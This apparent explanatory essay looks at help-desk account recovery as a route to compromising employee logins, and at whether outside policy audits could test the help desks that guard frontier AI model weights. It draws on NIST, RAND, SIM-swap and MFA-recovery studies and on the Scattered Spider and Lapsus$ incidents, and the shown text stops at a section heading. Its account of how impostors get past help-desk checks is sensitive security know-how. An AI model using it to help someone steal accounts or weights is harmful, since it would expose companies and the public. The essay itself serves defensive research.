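# Help-desk account recovery and the security of frontier model weights: what a policy audit could test

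## Account recovery, help desks and model weights

Account recovery is how an organisation restores access to someone who has lost a password, phone or security key. Companies often handle it through a help desk, whose staff decide whether the person asking owns the account and, if so, reset the login. If they mistake a stranger for the owner, the stranger gets the account, however strong the original login was.

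Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models mostly keep theirs secret, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. To copy them, a person has to get through a chain of accounts, approvals, devices and software interfaces. Some of those accounts belong to employees, who sometimes lose the keys they use to sign in.

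Researchers have tested the identity checks of phone carriers and websites without the companies' cooperation, in studies called security policy audits. Few authors have directly addressed whether the same method could reveal anything useful about the processes that guard frontier model weights. The answer depends on how closely those processes resemble ordinary company IT, and on whether anyone could responsibly test them without the developer's consent.

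### Logging in

Authentication checks, at each login, that a person controls the secrets attached to an account. It uses three kinds of evidence, called factors: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a security key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication requires two different kinds, so a thief who learns the password still lacks the second factor.

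*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main US reference on the subject. It sets out three authentication assurance levels (AALs). AAL1 requires only one factor. AAL2 requires two, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. AAL3 also requires two, but one must be a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware, and the login must resist phishing. NIST published this final text, SP 800-63B-4, on 31 July 2025, replacing an edition last updated in March 2020. It is written for government systems, but private companies may adopt it voluntarily.

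Phishing means luring someone to a fake site that collects their login. A six-digit code offers limited protection, since the fake site can pass it straight on to the real one. A security key built to the FIDO industry standard gives a cryptographic response that depends on the address of the site requesting it, so a response collected by a fake site is useless at the real one. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires protection to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Account recovery through a help desk makes security depend on human vigilance again.

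### A lost key

Suppose an engineer leaves her security key on a train. She needs the company to cancel the old key and enrol a new one, and these requests carry very different risks.

A lost key is easy to cancel. Under the NIST guidelines, the service must treat it as stolen and disable it promptly, and the owner needs only one authentication factor to report the loss. The reasoning is that leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake.

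Enrolment, which NIST calls binding, means registering a new device, app or key as a way to prove identity for an account. If the engineer has a spare key, she logs in with it and registers a replacement. To add a key, she must log in at the highest authentication level the account supports or the highest at which the new key will be used, whichever is lower. Her login with an existing key authorises the new one, and the service notifies her of the addition through a separate channel. NIST does not class this as recovery, and it advises services to encourage everyone to keep at least two means of logging in.

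An employee who loses her security key and has no spare can no longer prove her identity to the login system, so she contacts the help desk. An agent must then decide from other evidence whether she is the account holder, a step called identity verification. The agent makes the checks the company prescribes and enrols a new key, which the account accepts exactly as it accepted the old one. If the caller was someone else, the login system cannot detect it.

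An attacker can get into an account through the normal login or through help-desk recovery, so the account is only as secure as the weaker of the two. Better security keys strengthen only the login. Employees can also lose the keys the company issues, and may then need the help desk to restore their access.

Temoshok and colleagues describe recovery as the "weak point" of many authentication mechanisms for two reasons. Few good options remain once a user has lost the usual proof of identity, and call centres cost money, which pushes organisations towards cheaper and often less secure substitutes. Human help adds the risk of social engineering, in which an attacker persuades a person to grant access instead of breaking the software, which would be harder. Narayanan and Lee (2022), in *Security policy audits*, call password recovery the "Achilles' heel" of online authentication and knew of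 no large-scale audit of it. They also cite a 2021 industry report that ranked call-centre fraud as the leading cause of takeovers of financial accounts. That ranking concerns customers phoning a bank, so it only suggests that employees' calls to their own IT department may carry a similar risk.

### The rule and what staff do with it

A recovery system can fail in its policy (the written rules) or in its process (what staff do when a request arrives). Narayanan and Lee of Princeton University found both kinds of failure at US phone carriers. One carrier's policy accepted details of recent incoming calls as proof of identity. People other than the subscriber can influence those details, so an agent who followed the policy perfectly could still hand an account to the wrong person. In other cases the process failed because agents forgot to check the caller's identity, gave hints or disclosed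 personal information, or went ahead after the caller had failed the check.

A company can fix a bad policy by rewriting it, but fixing a bad process requires training, or software that stops an agent from continuing until the check has succeeded. Anyone who reads the rulebook can spot a bad policy, whereas finding a bad process requires records of real requests or a live test. Narayanan and Lee had access to neither the rulebooks nor the records, so they telephoned the carriers about accounts of their own.

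### What NIST requires for recovery

The guidelines recognise four general methods of recovery:

- **Saved codes.** The service issues a long random code (at least 64 bits), which the user keeps offline and can use once.
- **Issued codes.** The service sends a code of at least six digits to an address already on file. It expires after ten minutes by text or voice call, after 24 hours by email, and after 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
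- **Recovery contacts.** The code goes to a trusted associate whom the user named in advance.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** The user goes through part of the original identity check again.

Which of these suffice depends on the account's highest login level and, at AAL3, on how thoroughly the service first checked the owner's identity. NIST grades that initial check by identity assurance level, from IAL1 to IAL3. IAL3, the strictest, involves an attended on-site session where the service records a biometric such as a fingerprint or a face.

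| Account's highest level | What login takes | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor | One code: saved, issued or sent to a recovery contact |
| AAL2 | Two factors | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code plus a login factor the user still has; or repeated identity proofing |
| AAL3, owner checked at IAL1 or IAL2 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant hardware-held key | The same as for AAL2 |
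| AAL3, owner checked at IAL3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant hardware-held key | A biometric match against the sample taken on site |

In the AAL3 rows, two codes are enough to recover an account that normally requires a hardware key, unless the owner once attended an on-site check. Unlike the key, typed codes are not phishing-resistant. A company could therefore comply fully with the standard and still have a recovery process that is weaker than its login. The biometric requirement at IAL3 narrows that gap, but everyone must first attend an on-site check.

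These rules barely cover help desks. A service may add its own recovery method, such as interaction with an agent (NIST's example), if it bases the choice on a risk analysis and documents it. NIST does not explain how this permission fits with the fixed lists for AAL2 and AAL3. On a cautious reading, an agent must still collect what the relevant list requires. Elsewhere, the guidelines prohibit services from using voice as a biometric for authentication, which matters to any desk that works by telephone.

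Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the account's owner, and at AAL3 the notice goes by post as well. This is a sensible safeguard when the damage can be undone, since the owner of a hijacked email account can read the notice, complain and get the account back. It does much less good if the notice arrives after someone has copied a file.

### What weights are and why theft is final

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singles them out for protection because they condense everything that went into training, including the data, the algorithms and the computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids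 that expense, but needs the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the weights, and machines to run it on. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

A developer cannot reverse the theft of its model weights, because the thief has a copy. The developer still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft. A company can lock a user account that an attacker has taken over because the account is on the company's machines, but it cannot disable stolen weights on the thief's machines. The thief can also make more copies, and can run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer built around its own service. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company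 Mistral in early 2024.

The US telecommunications agency NTIA, writing about openly released weights, observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. A developer might therefore still be able to obstruct a thief who rents computing power. Takedown requests would do little against a government with its own data centres, and in either case they would not make the weights secret again.

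### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 2024 report also supplied the vocabulary that most later work on weight security uses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sets out two matching scales. The first sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind a single operation. Each class includes the abilities of those below it, and the classes are points on a continuum.

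| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, far fewer resources but real access |
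| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The second scale grades defences by the attackers they should stop. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and one at SL3 crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, the kind that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. That more cautious wording fits RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody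 could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

RAND made minor changes to the report in June 2024. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the research know-how behind AI models. It reprints both scales and is presented as an addition to the weights framework. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a new set for know-how. The nearest thing to a successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside RAND and covers only the top level. It is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 for a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It uses the same adversary, with about 1,000 people and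 up to $1 billion.

Help-desk attacks fit awkwardly into this scheme, particularly into OC3. RAND put syndicates and insiders together in that class because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though an outside syndicate starts with money but no access and an insider with access but no money. Someone who gets a help desk to reset an employee's login starts with part of that employee's access, and may have spent far less than a syndicate would. RAND also notes that measures that reduce the risk from insiders reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. How much the impostor gains depends on how much access the employee's account gives to the weights.

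## What a security policy audit is, and what published audits found

Researchers can measure how readily companies restore an account to the wrong person, and a few have tried, nearly always with customer accounts. They opened accounts, pretended to have lost access, and recorded what it took to get back in.

### Audits without the company's help

Companies often pay for security audits, in which their own staff or a hired firm check the systems against a standard, or professionals try to break in and report how they did it (a penetration test). Narayanan and Lee instead use "audit" to mean research on a company's rules and practices that outsiders do without its cooperation, on behalf of the people who depend on its service. This research is also more exploratory than most commercial audits, because the researchers often have no checklist and do not know beforehand what kind of flaw they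 will find.

The case for bypassing the company depends on who bears the loss from a mistake. If a phone carrier gives a customer's number to a thief, the customer may lose her savings while the carrier loses very little. Narayanan and Lee hypothesize that this is why carriers tolerate weak checks, and that websites regard stolen phone numbers as somebody else's problem. Stolen weights are an AI developer's own loss, so it has more reason than a carrier to look for the flaw itself, though other people would bear much of the harm if a thief misused the model.

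The attacker in these studies is what Narayanan and Lee call a "UI-bound adversary" (UI for user interface), someone who does only what any ordinary user can do, such as phoning customer service, filling in a form or clicking "forgot password". This attacker needs no special tools or software flaw, so a researcher who becomes a customer has everything the attacker has and can run an audit with simple equipment. However, the audit can observe only the parts of a company that an ordinary user can reach.

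Academic security researchers have mostly overlooked this attacker. Narayanan and Lee sorted all 114 papers at the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences. They counted 54 mainly about software, 48 about protocols and design, six about hardware, five about users, one about economics and none about policies. This is a narrow sample, and they were arguing for more work like their own, but even a generous recount would probably find few policy papers. They attribute this to reviewers' preference for new technology and sophisticated attacks, and to software being much easier to study than an organisation closed to outsiders.

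### Fifty phone calls

The published audit that most resembles a help-desk test is *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). It examined what five US carriers required before moving a customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to its number. If an impostor requests the move and succeeds (a SIM swap), the victim's calls and texts, including any login codes, go to the impostor's phone.

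The researchers created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile, fifty accounts in all. Prepaid accounts need no credit check, so one researcher could open many. For at least a week, the team made calls and sent texts from every account to give it a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants then phoned customer service about each account and asked for a SIM swap. All followed the same script and played a deliberately weak attacker, who began with only the customer's name and phone number and used no persuasion beyond persistence. When an agent agreed, the team placed test calls to confirm that the service had moved.

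Thirty-nine of the fifty calls succeeded, including all thirty to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. The calls went wrong in three ways, which varied by carrier.

The three largest carriers accepted weak evidence of identity. In all thirty calls, the agent eventually accepted a detail of the account's recent history that people other than the subscriber can influence. These carriers also had better checks, such as a PIN, and agents always asked for the PIN first, but a caller who failed it got another question. In the successful calls, the assistants passed at most one check, after failing all the earlier ones. An account was therefore only as safe as its easiest check, and adding a strong check did not help as long as the weak ones stayed.

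The two smaller carriers asked only for information that the simulated attacker could not supply. Their agents still let callers through without a correct answer, six times at Tracfone and three times at US Mobile. Lee and colleagues infer that the agents' software did not require a completed identity check before allowing the change. They also warn against reading these carriers' lower numbers as good security, because most of their questions concerned facts that a real attacker could find in public records, which the simulated attacker did not search.

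Several agents disclosed parts of the customer's address or email before verifying the caller, and one told the caller whether successive guesses were getting closer to the right answer. They could do this because the answers were on their screens. Lee and colleagues recommend hiding customer details from agents until the caller has passed verification, and responding to failed attempts with a delay and a notice to the customer.

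These results date from 2019. T-Mobile has since dropped one of the weak checks, and US regulators adopted stricter rules in 2023. The results may also have been particular to cheap accounts. In December 2019 the team repeated the exercise with postpaid accounts (the kind with a contract and a monthly bill) at the three largest carriers and saw tentative signs of stronger checks. Postpaid accounts require a real identity, so team members signed up as themselves and managed only one account per carrier. A single call can reveal one check without ruling out a weaker one. Still, these signs matter for extrapolation, because a company may guard its more valuable accounts quite differently from the ones researchers can easily open.

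### What ten out of ten can show

Ten successes in ten calls looks like certainty, and it is worth working out how far from certainty it is. Suppose that each call to a carrier succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is then *p* multiplied by itself ten times, or *p*¹⁰. An exact 95% confidence interval leaves out every value of *p* so low that ten straight successes would have been a fluke with a chance below 2.5%. (The other 2.5% belongs to values that are too high, but no value is too high to fit ten successes.) The cut-off is where

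*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

The interval therefore runs from about 69% to 100%. The same method gives wider intervals for the two smaller carriers.

| Carrier | Successful calls out of ten | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Verizon | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Tracfone | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| US Mobile | 3 | 7% to 65% |

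Ten calls were enough to show that the large carriers had a serious problem. If their agents had stopped this attacker even half the time, all ten calls would have succeeded only about one time in a thousand. The calls do not show that the agents never stopped anyone, because a carrier that turned away one impostor in ten would still let ten in a row through about 35% of the time. They also do not show whether US Mobile was safer than Tracfone, since the two intervals mostly overlap.

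By the same method, a help desk that refuses all ten callers could still be letting in as many as 31% of such callers. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 370 refusals in a row, or nearly 300 hours at the pace of the SIM-swap study. An audit of ordinary size can therefore expose a bad help desk quickly, but passing one doesn't establish that a desk is secure, especially where a single mistake could release a file that nobody can get back.

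The number of calls an auditor needs also depends on the kind of flaw. A few calls will reveal a bad written rule, because agents apply it every time. But if the rule is sound and one call in fifty reaches an agent who forgets to apply it, an auditor who makes ten calls would miss the lapse about four times in five.

Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for whether prepaid customers resemble other customers or whether a carrier behaves today as it did in 2019. The combined figure of 39 out of 50 needs particular care because each carrier got ten calls regardless of its size. The study found that four out of five scripted calls to five prepaid services succeeded, and it had no data on how often real criminals succeed. But in 2021 the acting chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, whom Lee and colleagues quote on their project page, interpreted it as finding that four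 out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed.

### Websites, old numbers and passwords

The damage a thief can do with a stolen phone number depends on which services use it to verify their users. For the second half of their study, Lee and colleagues started from a public list of more than 1,300 websites, found 361 that sent login codes by text message, and managed to open accounts at 145. They checked each site's login, enrolment and recovery pages and recorded which combinations of settings a user could choose.

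At 17 of the 145 sites, a user could end up with an account that a SIM swap alone would open. These sites asked for a password and a texted code at login, but they also let users reset a forgotten password by text, so control of the phone number was enough to get past both factors. Thirteen of the 17 made this arrangement the default or recommended it. A finding more relevant to recovery is that ten sites recommended a strong second factor while also suggesting a weak one as a backup. None of these weaknesses involved a mistake by an agent, and the researchers could find them without speaking to anybody. The sites' designers had apparently never considered the login and recovery processes together.

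Phone numbers also change hands legitimately. Americans give up about 35 million a year, and carriers reassign them. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, sampled 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new subscribers. They found that 171 were still linked to existing accounts at popular websites, and that 100 matched login details that had leaked onto the web. A new subscriber might therefore receive codes meant for the previous one. The researchers confirmed that accounts existed but did not take any over. They had also picked numbers that looked recycled, so the 66% rate (171 of 259) does not describe all the numbers on offer. Even so, the study shows how an identity check can become unreliable without anybody changing it, because the phone number on file is no longer good evidence of identity once the customer gives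 it up.

The fourth Princeton study, *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022), examined the rules for choosing passwords on 120 of the most popular sites. Not all the sites published their rules, so the team inferred them from about 5,000 attempts to change passwords. Only 13% of the sites followed all the practices that earlier research recommends. Three-quarters did not stop users from choosing the most common passwords, and 45% required particular types of character, which annoys people and adds little security. Only 19% of the sites had strength meters, and nearly half of those used the meter to push users towards certain types of character.

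Larger measurements have since supported part of this. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023), which notes that manual work had kept earlier studies small, found that between 12% and 28% of sites block common passwords, depending on the sites' popularity. The earlier manual sample had implied about 25% among top sites. This gives some confidence in the manual method for rules that a computer applies identically to everyone, but there is no comparable check on the fifty phone calls.

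### When the second factor is lost

An engineer who loses her security key is in a similar position to a website user who loses a phone. Two teams published studies of the website user's situation in 2023.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, first reviewed the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer multi-factor authentication. The most common advice to locked-out users was to contact the site's support staff (38% of sites) or use a backup code saved earlier (35%). A quarter of the sites published no advice. In August and September 2022, the team opened accounts at 71 sites, switched on a second factor, waited a week and asked to regain access without it. They still had the password and access to the email inbox, but acted as though they had lost both the second factor and the backup codes.

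They recovered 37 of the 71 accounts, failed to recover 30 and never heard back about the other four. Access to the email inbox was enough for 26 of the 37. In four cases the site restored the account at once without asking any questions. In other cases, knowing details about the account was enough, and some of these were public or easy to guess. Amft and colleagues conclude that much of this recovery is about as secure as an email account, or as the security questions that researchers have criticised since at least 2008. A user who adds a second factor because passwords and inboxes get stolen gets little extra protection if the account can be recovered this way.

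Other sites were stricter. Ten accepted only the original second factor or the registered backup. Thirteen required identity documents or other sensitive papers, which the researchers declined to send. Three switched off the second factor only after a waiting period of three to fourteen days, during which they sent repeated warnings so that the real owner could object. A waiting period delays honest users, but it does not require the agent to judge anyone's identity. It works only if the owner reads the warnings.

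None of the help pages completely matched the team's experience, and nine sites restored accounts after explicitly warning that they would not. This is perhaps the best argument for the method, because an outsider who read those nine sites' published rules would have rated them among the strictest in the sample.

In two further cases, a site built for business teams asked the account's owner to approve the reset. The researchers had opened one-person accounts, so the approval request went to the same inbox they had used to ask for help, and they approved it. Requiring two people to agree protects an account only if something ensures that the requester and the approver are different people.

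Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, ran a similar test on 78 popular services and regained access to 52.6% of them, compared with 52.1% for Amft and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether honest users get any help. During set-up, 28 services did not mention that a second factor can be lost. When the team tried to log in without the second factor, 14 services offered neither a route to support nor a reminder to use a backup. Gerlitz and colleagues found no common practice at any stage. Amft and colleagues catalogued 17 kinds of outcome on the help pages and could not identify a best practice.

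The researchers owned the accounts, so a site that let them back in had served its customer correctly, and neither figure is a success rate for thieves. The security concern is how little proof the site required. The testers also started with a good deal of information. *SoK* (2024), a review of web authentication, notes that earlier work on second factors generally assumes that the user still has the password and that the provider can reset the rest. The SIM-swap callers had a name and a phone number. The success rates, half in one study and nearly four-fifths in the other, therefore do not show whether websites have stricter checks than phone carriers.

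Narayanan and Lee said they knew of no large-scale audit of password recovery. That remark needs qualifying, because *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, measured how websites reset passwords by email. But that study examined a single point of failure, the registered inbox, and involved no conversations with support staff.

The most recent audit also excluded recovery with human help. In *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) described nine sets of tests on 22 popular websites. The tests varied which recovery methods an account had, whether the user had verified them, and whether the request came from a familiar device. Every site had at least one security issue, but the bar was low because the team counted design flaws and missing good practice, such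 as the lack of an activity log, along with gaps in policy. The gaps in policy were still serious, as some sites stopped asking for the second factor during recovery and some did not make the user choose a new password afterwards. Most of the attacks the team considered require someone who already controls the victim's email or phone.

Rao and colleagues argue that weaknesses of this sort mostly fall outside the scope of ordinary commercial vulnerability scans and penetration tests, because no software is broken. If they are right, a company could pass its regular security tests every year even though nobody has ever examined its recovery process. A company can ask its testers to include recovery, but it has to think of doing so.

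### What the method costs

Audits of this kind require time more than money. Narayanan and Lee report how many hours data collection took for each of the Princeton studies, so the time per observation is easy to calculate.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Hours | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM swaps | 50 phone calls | 40 | 48 minutes |
| Text-message logins | 145 websites | 90 | 37 minutes |
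| Recycled numbers | 259 phone numbers | 70 | 16 minutes |
| Password rules | 120 websites | 200 to 300 | 100 to 150 minutes |

All four together took 400 to 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. The team tried to save labour and mostly failed. They saw no way to automate the phone calls, automation gave poor results on password rules, and paid online workers lacked the expertise. Narayanan and Lee saw some benefit in doing the work by hand, because people who do so notice things. For example, the team started the password study with one research question and added two more after they began using the sites.

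Audits done by hand can be inconsistent. If one caller is charming and another is curt, an apparent difference between two carriers may come from the callers. The SIM-swap team therefore gave every caller the same script, with prepared responses for various contingencies. In the password study, a second researcher repeated the work on a sample of the sites. Neither precaution removes judgement altogether, and Narayanan and Lee say that callers still had to improvise.

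Narayanan and Lee also had to quantify the problem. One example is usually enough to prove a software bug, because the bug will be there the next time, but a company shown one careless agent can say the mistake was that agent's alone. Fixing a policy also involves trade-offs. Stricter checks lock out more honest customers, so a regulator will want to know how large the problem is before requiring them. Narayanan and Lee acknowledge that they had some luck, since all thirty of their attempts succeeded and they didn't need elaborate statistics.

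The first ethical problem is that the agents have not agreed to take part in an experiment and could get into trouble for failing it. Lee and colleagues did not record the calls or note anything that would identify an agent. They obtained approval from Princeton's institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects, which decided that the agents were human subjects. Board approval is evidently a poor guide to where the limits should be. Dozens of other boards had decided that comparable "mystery shopper" studies did not involve human subjects, and the Princeton board ruled that reading strangers' text messages on recycled phone numbers would not be human-subjects research. The researchers decided by themselves not to read the messages.

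Amft and colleagues had to deceive support staff, because staff who knew about the study might have behaved differently. The team skipped volunteer-run sites and 20 sites whose terms of service forbade such a test, and sent only one request to each remaining site. Afterwards they wrote to every service to explain the study and offer withdrawal. Four services withdrew, and the team deleted their data. These safeguards gave companies some say over whether they appear in the results, and nobody can tell whether the absent ones were better or worse than the rest.

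Narayanan and Lee also limited their study to large companies, reasoning that a test might seriously burden a one-person start-up but would add very little to the workload of a firm with millions of users. By that reasoning, a small team inside a large company would also deserve some protection if its two or three members handle every request of a certain kind.

The researchers also tested their own accounts, with the recycled numbers as a partial exception. This avoided putting other people's property at risk, but the test accounts were new and empty, with hardly any history. Some support staff told Amft and colleagues that they would restore the account because it was barely used and no harm could come of it. Others refused for the same reason and suggested opening a new one. It is hard to know what either group would have done with an account that mattered. A sensible company would ask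 for more proof when more is at stake, and an audit that uses empty accounts would miss this. It would also miss agents who bend the rules because a caller sounds important.

### Desks that serve employees

None of these studies tested a help desk that serves an organisation's own staff. The SIM-swap calls went to customer service. When the same team studied websites, it had to leave out those that required an enterprise sign-up, and Amft and colleagues excluded 25 sites that required an existing contract or membership of a group. Narayanan and Lee wrote that call-centre checks deserved study at banks, card companies, government services and hospitals, but those checks are also for the public.

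Amft and colleagues came across the employee's situation in their survey of help pages. On 159 of the 1,303 sites, the advice to a user without a second factor was to contact a local administrator, meaning someone in the user's own organisation. This advice was especially common on university sites. The team had no such administrator to contact, so how these administrators decide whom to believe remains unknown.

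A few studies examine organisations in other ways. Lee and colleagues examined multi-factor authentication products that three vendors sell to companies, and judged that the settings of two of them gave users too little control over the balance between security and convenience. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) compares universities with the official standards, but does not test whether their help desks would grant a reset. Narayanan and Lee mention that researchers in human-computer interaction have studied security habits inside newsrooms and software teams, with the organisations' knowledge. As of late 2026, no published audit in Narayanan and Lee's sense appears to have tested a staff help desk. One obstacle is that only employees can ask an employer for a new security key, whereas anybody can become a customer of a phone company.

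The customer studies still give some idea of what to look for. Whether callers are customers or employees, an agent who can see the answers may give them away, and a list of alternative checks is only as strong as its weakest one. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because a carrier serves millions of strangers, while a company may have a few thousand employees whose managers and colleagues know their voices. The tests also included very little of the kind of login that a careful AI developer would use. Only one of the 71 accounts that Amft and colleagues opened had a hardware token as its main second factor, and although 179 of the 1,303 sites accepted such tokens for login, none offered them for recovery.

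## The view that AI companies share the ordinary help-desk weakness

Academic auditors have not published a test of a staff help desk, but since 2021 criminals have got into large, well-funded companies by persuading support staff to reset an employee's login. Official inquiries, company statements and a lawsuit document parts of this history.

Like other companies, an AI developer has employees who lose phones, contractors who need accounts, and somebody who must decide whether a locked-out caller really works there. If firms with large security budgets have got that decision wrong, an AI developer needs a specific reason to think its own help desk does better. Anyone who holds this view would expect a policy audit to find much the same faults at an AI developer as at a phone carrier, but would worry more about the AI developer's faults because some of its accounts could help an attacker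 reach model weights.

The argument combines sources on separate but related subjects. RAND writes about model weights and has little on help desks, while the official reports and court filings describe help desks at hotel, grocery and bleach companies.

### Lapsus$

The broadest official account is the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists that investigated major incidents. Lapsus$ was a loose extortion group, mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members as of April 2022, some of them juveniles. From late 2021 it attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stole source code and demanded payments that it rarely pursued. The Board received no evidence of state backing, and researchers saw the attackers exploit only publicly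 known software flaws.

In some of these attacks, support staff reset an account's credentials over the phone after the caller passed a check based on security questions, which anyone who has learned the answers can pass. Attackers also hijacked phone numbers, bought stolen passwords and paid employees for access. The Board pooled Lapsus$ with similar groups because experts could not reliably tell their attacks apart. Its review shows that help-desk resets worked against companies the Board considered well defended, but not how often they worked or how many help desks refused them.

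Many large companies hire outside firms to run customer and technical support, and the attackers went after several of these outsourcers. In January 2022 an intruder reached a service provider's internal tools through the computer of a support contractor at one of the provider's outsourcers. The intruder was targeting the provider's customers. Even customers with excellent help desks could have been exposed, because the weak point was at their provider's outsourcer. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations did not always include such suppliers in their risk assessments, and it recommended writing security requirements into their contracts.

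Its other main recommendation was to replace login codes sent by text or voice call with phishing-resistant methods such as FIDO keys. Some targets resisted the attacks, especially companies that used app-based or token-based second factors or quickly spotted suspicious account activity.

Lapsus$ once targeted a US phone carrier and tried to take over mobile accounts associated with staff of the FBI and the Department of Defense. It failed because those accounts had extra protection. This counts against the view that all of a company's accounts share the same weakness, since the carrier had trouble protecting ordinary customers but did protect a few people it knew to be at risk. An AI developer could do the same for the employees who can reach its weights. An outsider would find it hard to establish whether the extra protection covers account recovery as well as login.

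The Board depended on voluntary cooperation, and some organisations known to have been attacked declined to take part. It also complained that companies chronically underreport incidents. The public record therefore probably omits many successful attacks, and it surely omits most calls in which an agent refused the caller's request.

### Scattered Spider, MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

A second group, Scattered Spider, specialised in deceiving help desks. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023) is a joint advisory that seven agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom revised on 29 July 2025, using FBI investigations as recent as that June. Much of the older material concerns callers who posed as IT staff to deceive employees. The revision adds callers who posed as employees and persuaded help-desk staff to reset the password and move the account's second factor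 to a device the caller controlled. The agencies say the group targets large companies "and their contracted information technology (IT) help desks".

Scattered Spider is best known for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, but the agencies report that the group also copies source code, code-signing certificates and data held in cloud storage. This copying is relevant to AI developers because a company can restore locked files from a backup but cannot recall source code or model weights once they have been copied.

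The advisory's main defence against stolen logins is phishing-resistant authentication, which the agencies want on every service where it is feasible. They also recommend offline backups, tighter control over which software can run, staff training against deceptive calls, and monitoring for risky logins. Their recommendations do not cover what a help desk should check before it enrols someone's new key, so a company could follow all of them without changing its recovery process.

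For guidance on help-desk checks, the revised advisory points readers to *Incidents impacting retailers*, a blog post by Ellison and Whitehouse, two officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Under the same title, the government advice service Business Wales relays the recommendation that companies review how the help desk authenticates staff before resetting passwords, especially for staff with elevated privileges. The recommendation does not specify what a good check would be.

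MGM Resorts, the casino and hotel company, suffered a cyberattack in September 2023. Its chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, later said that the attack was partly social engineering and that the company's technical call centre was "the layer that got engineered". Trusona, which quotes him, has an interest in the story because it sells a product for verifying help-desk callers, but the admission is MGM's own. His quoted remarks do not identify which check failed. MGM told investors in October 2023 that the attack would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, largely through disruption to its hotels and casinos.

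The next large case involved the British retailer Marks and Spencer. The BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reported that hackers had targeted Marks and Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods within two weeks, and that the NCSC had responded by urging companies to review their password-reset processes. In July 2025 the chairman of Marks and Spencer, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in through impersonation and that a third party was involved. He gave few details, so this case is weaker support for the help-desk argument than MGM's. In May the company had told investors to expect the attack to reduce operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and other savings. In ICAEW's *What to learn from the M&S and Co-op cyber attacks*, a specialist said that the intruders were in the system for days before anybody detected them.

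The group then moved on to US retailers, insurers and airlines, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek also reported that the group's activity fell after arrests while other groups copied its methods, so arresting the callers evidently does not remove the weakness.

### Clorox and its contractor

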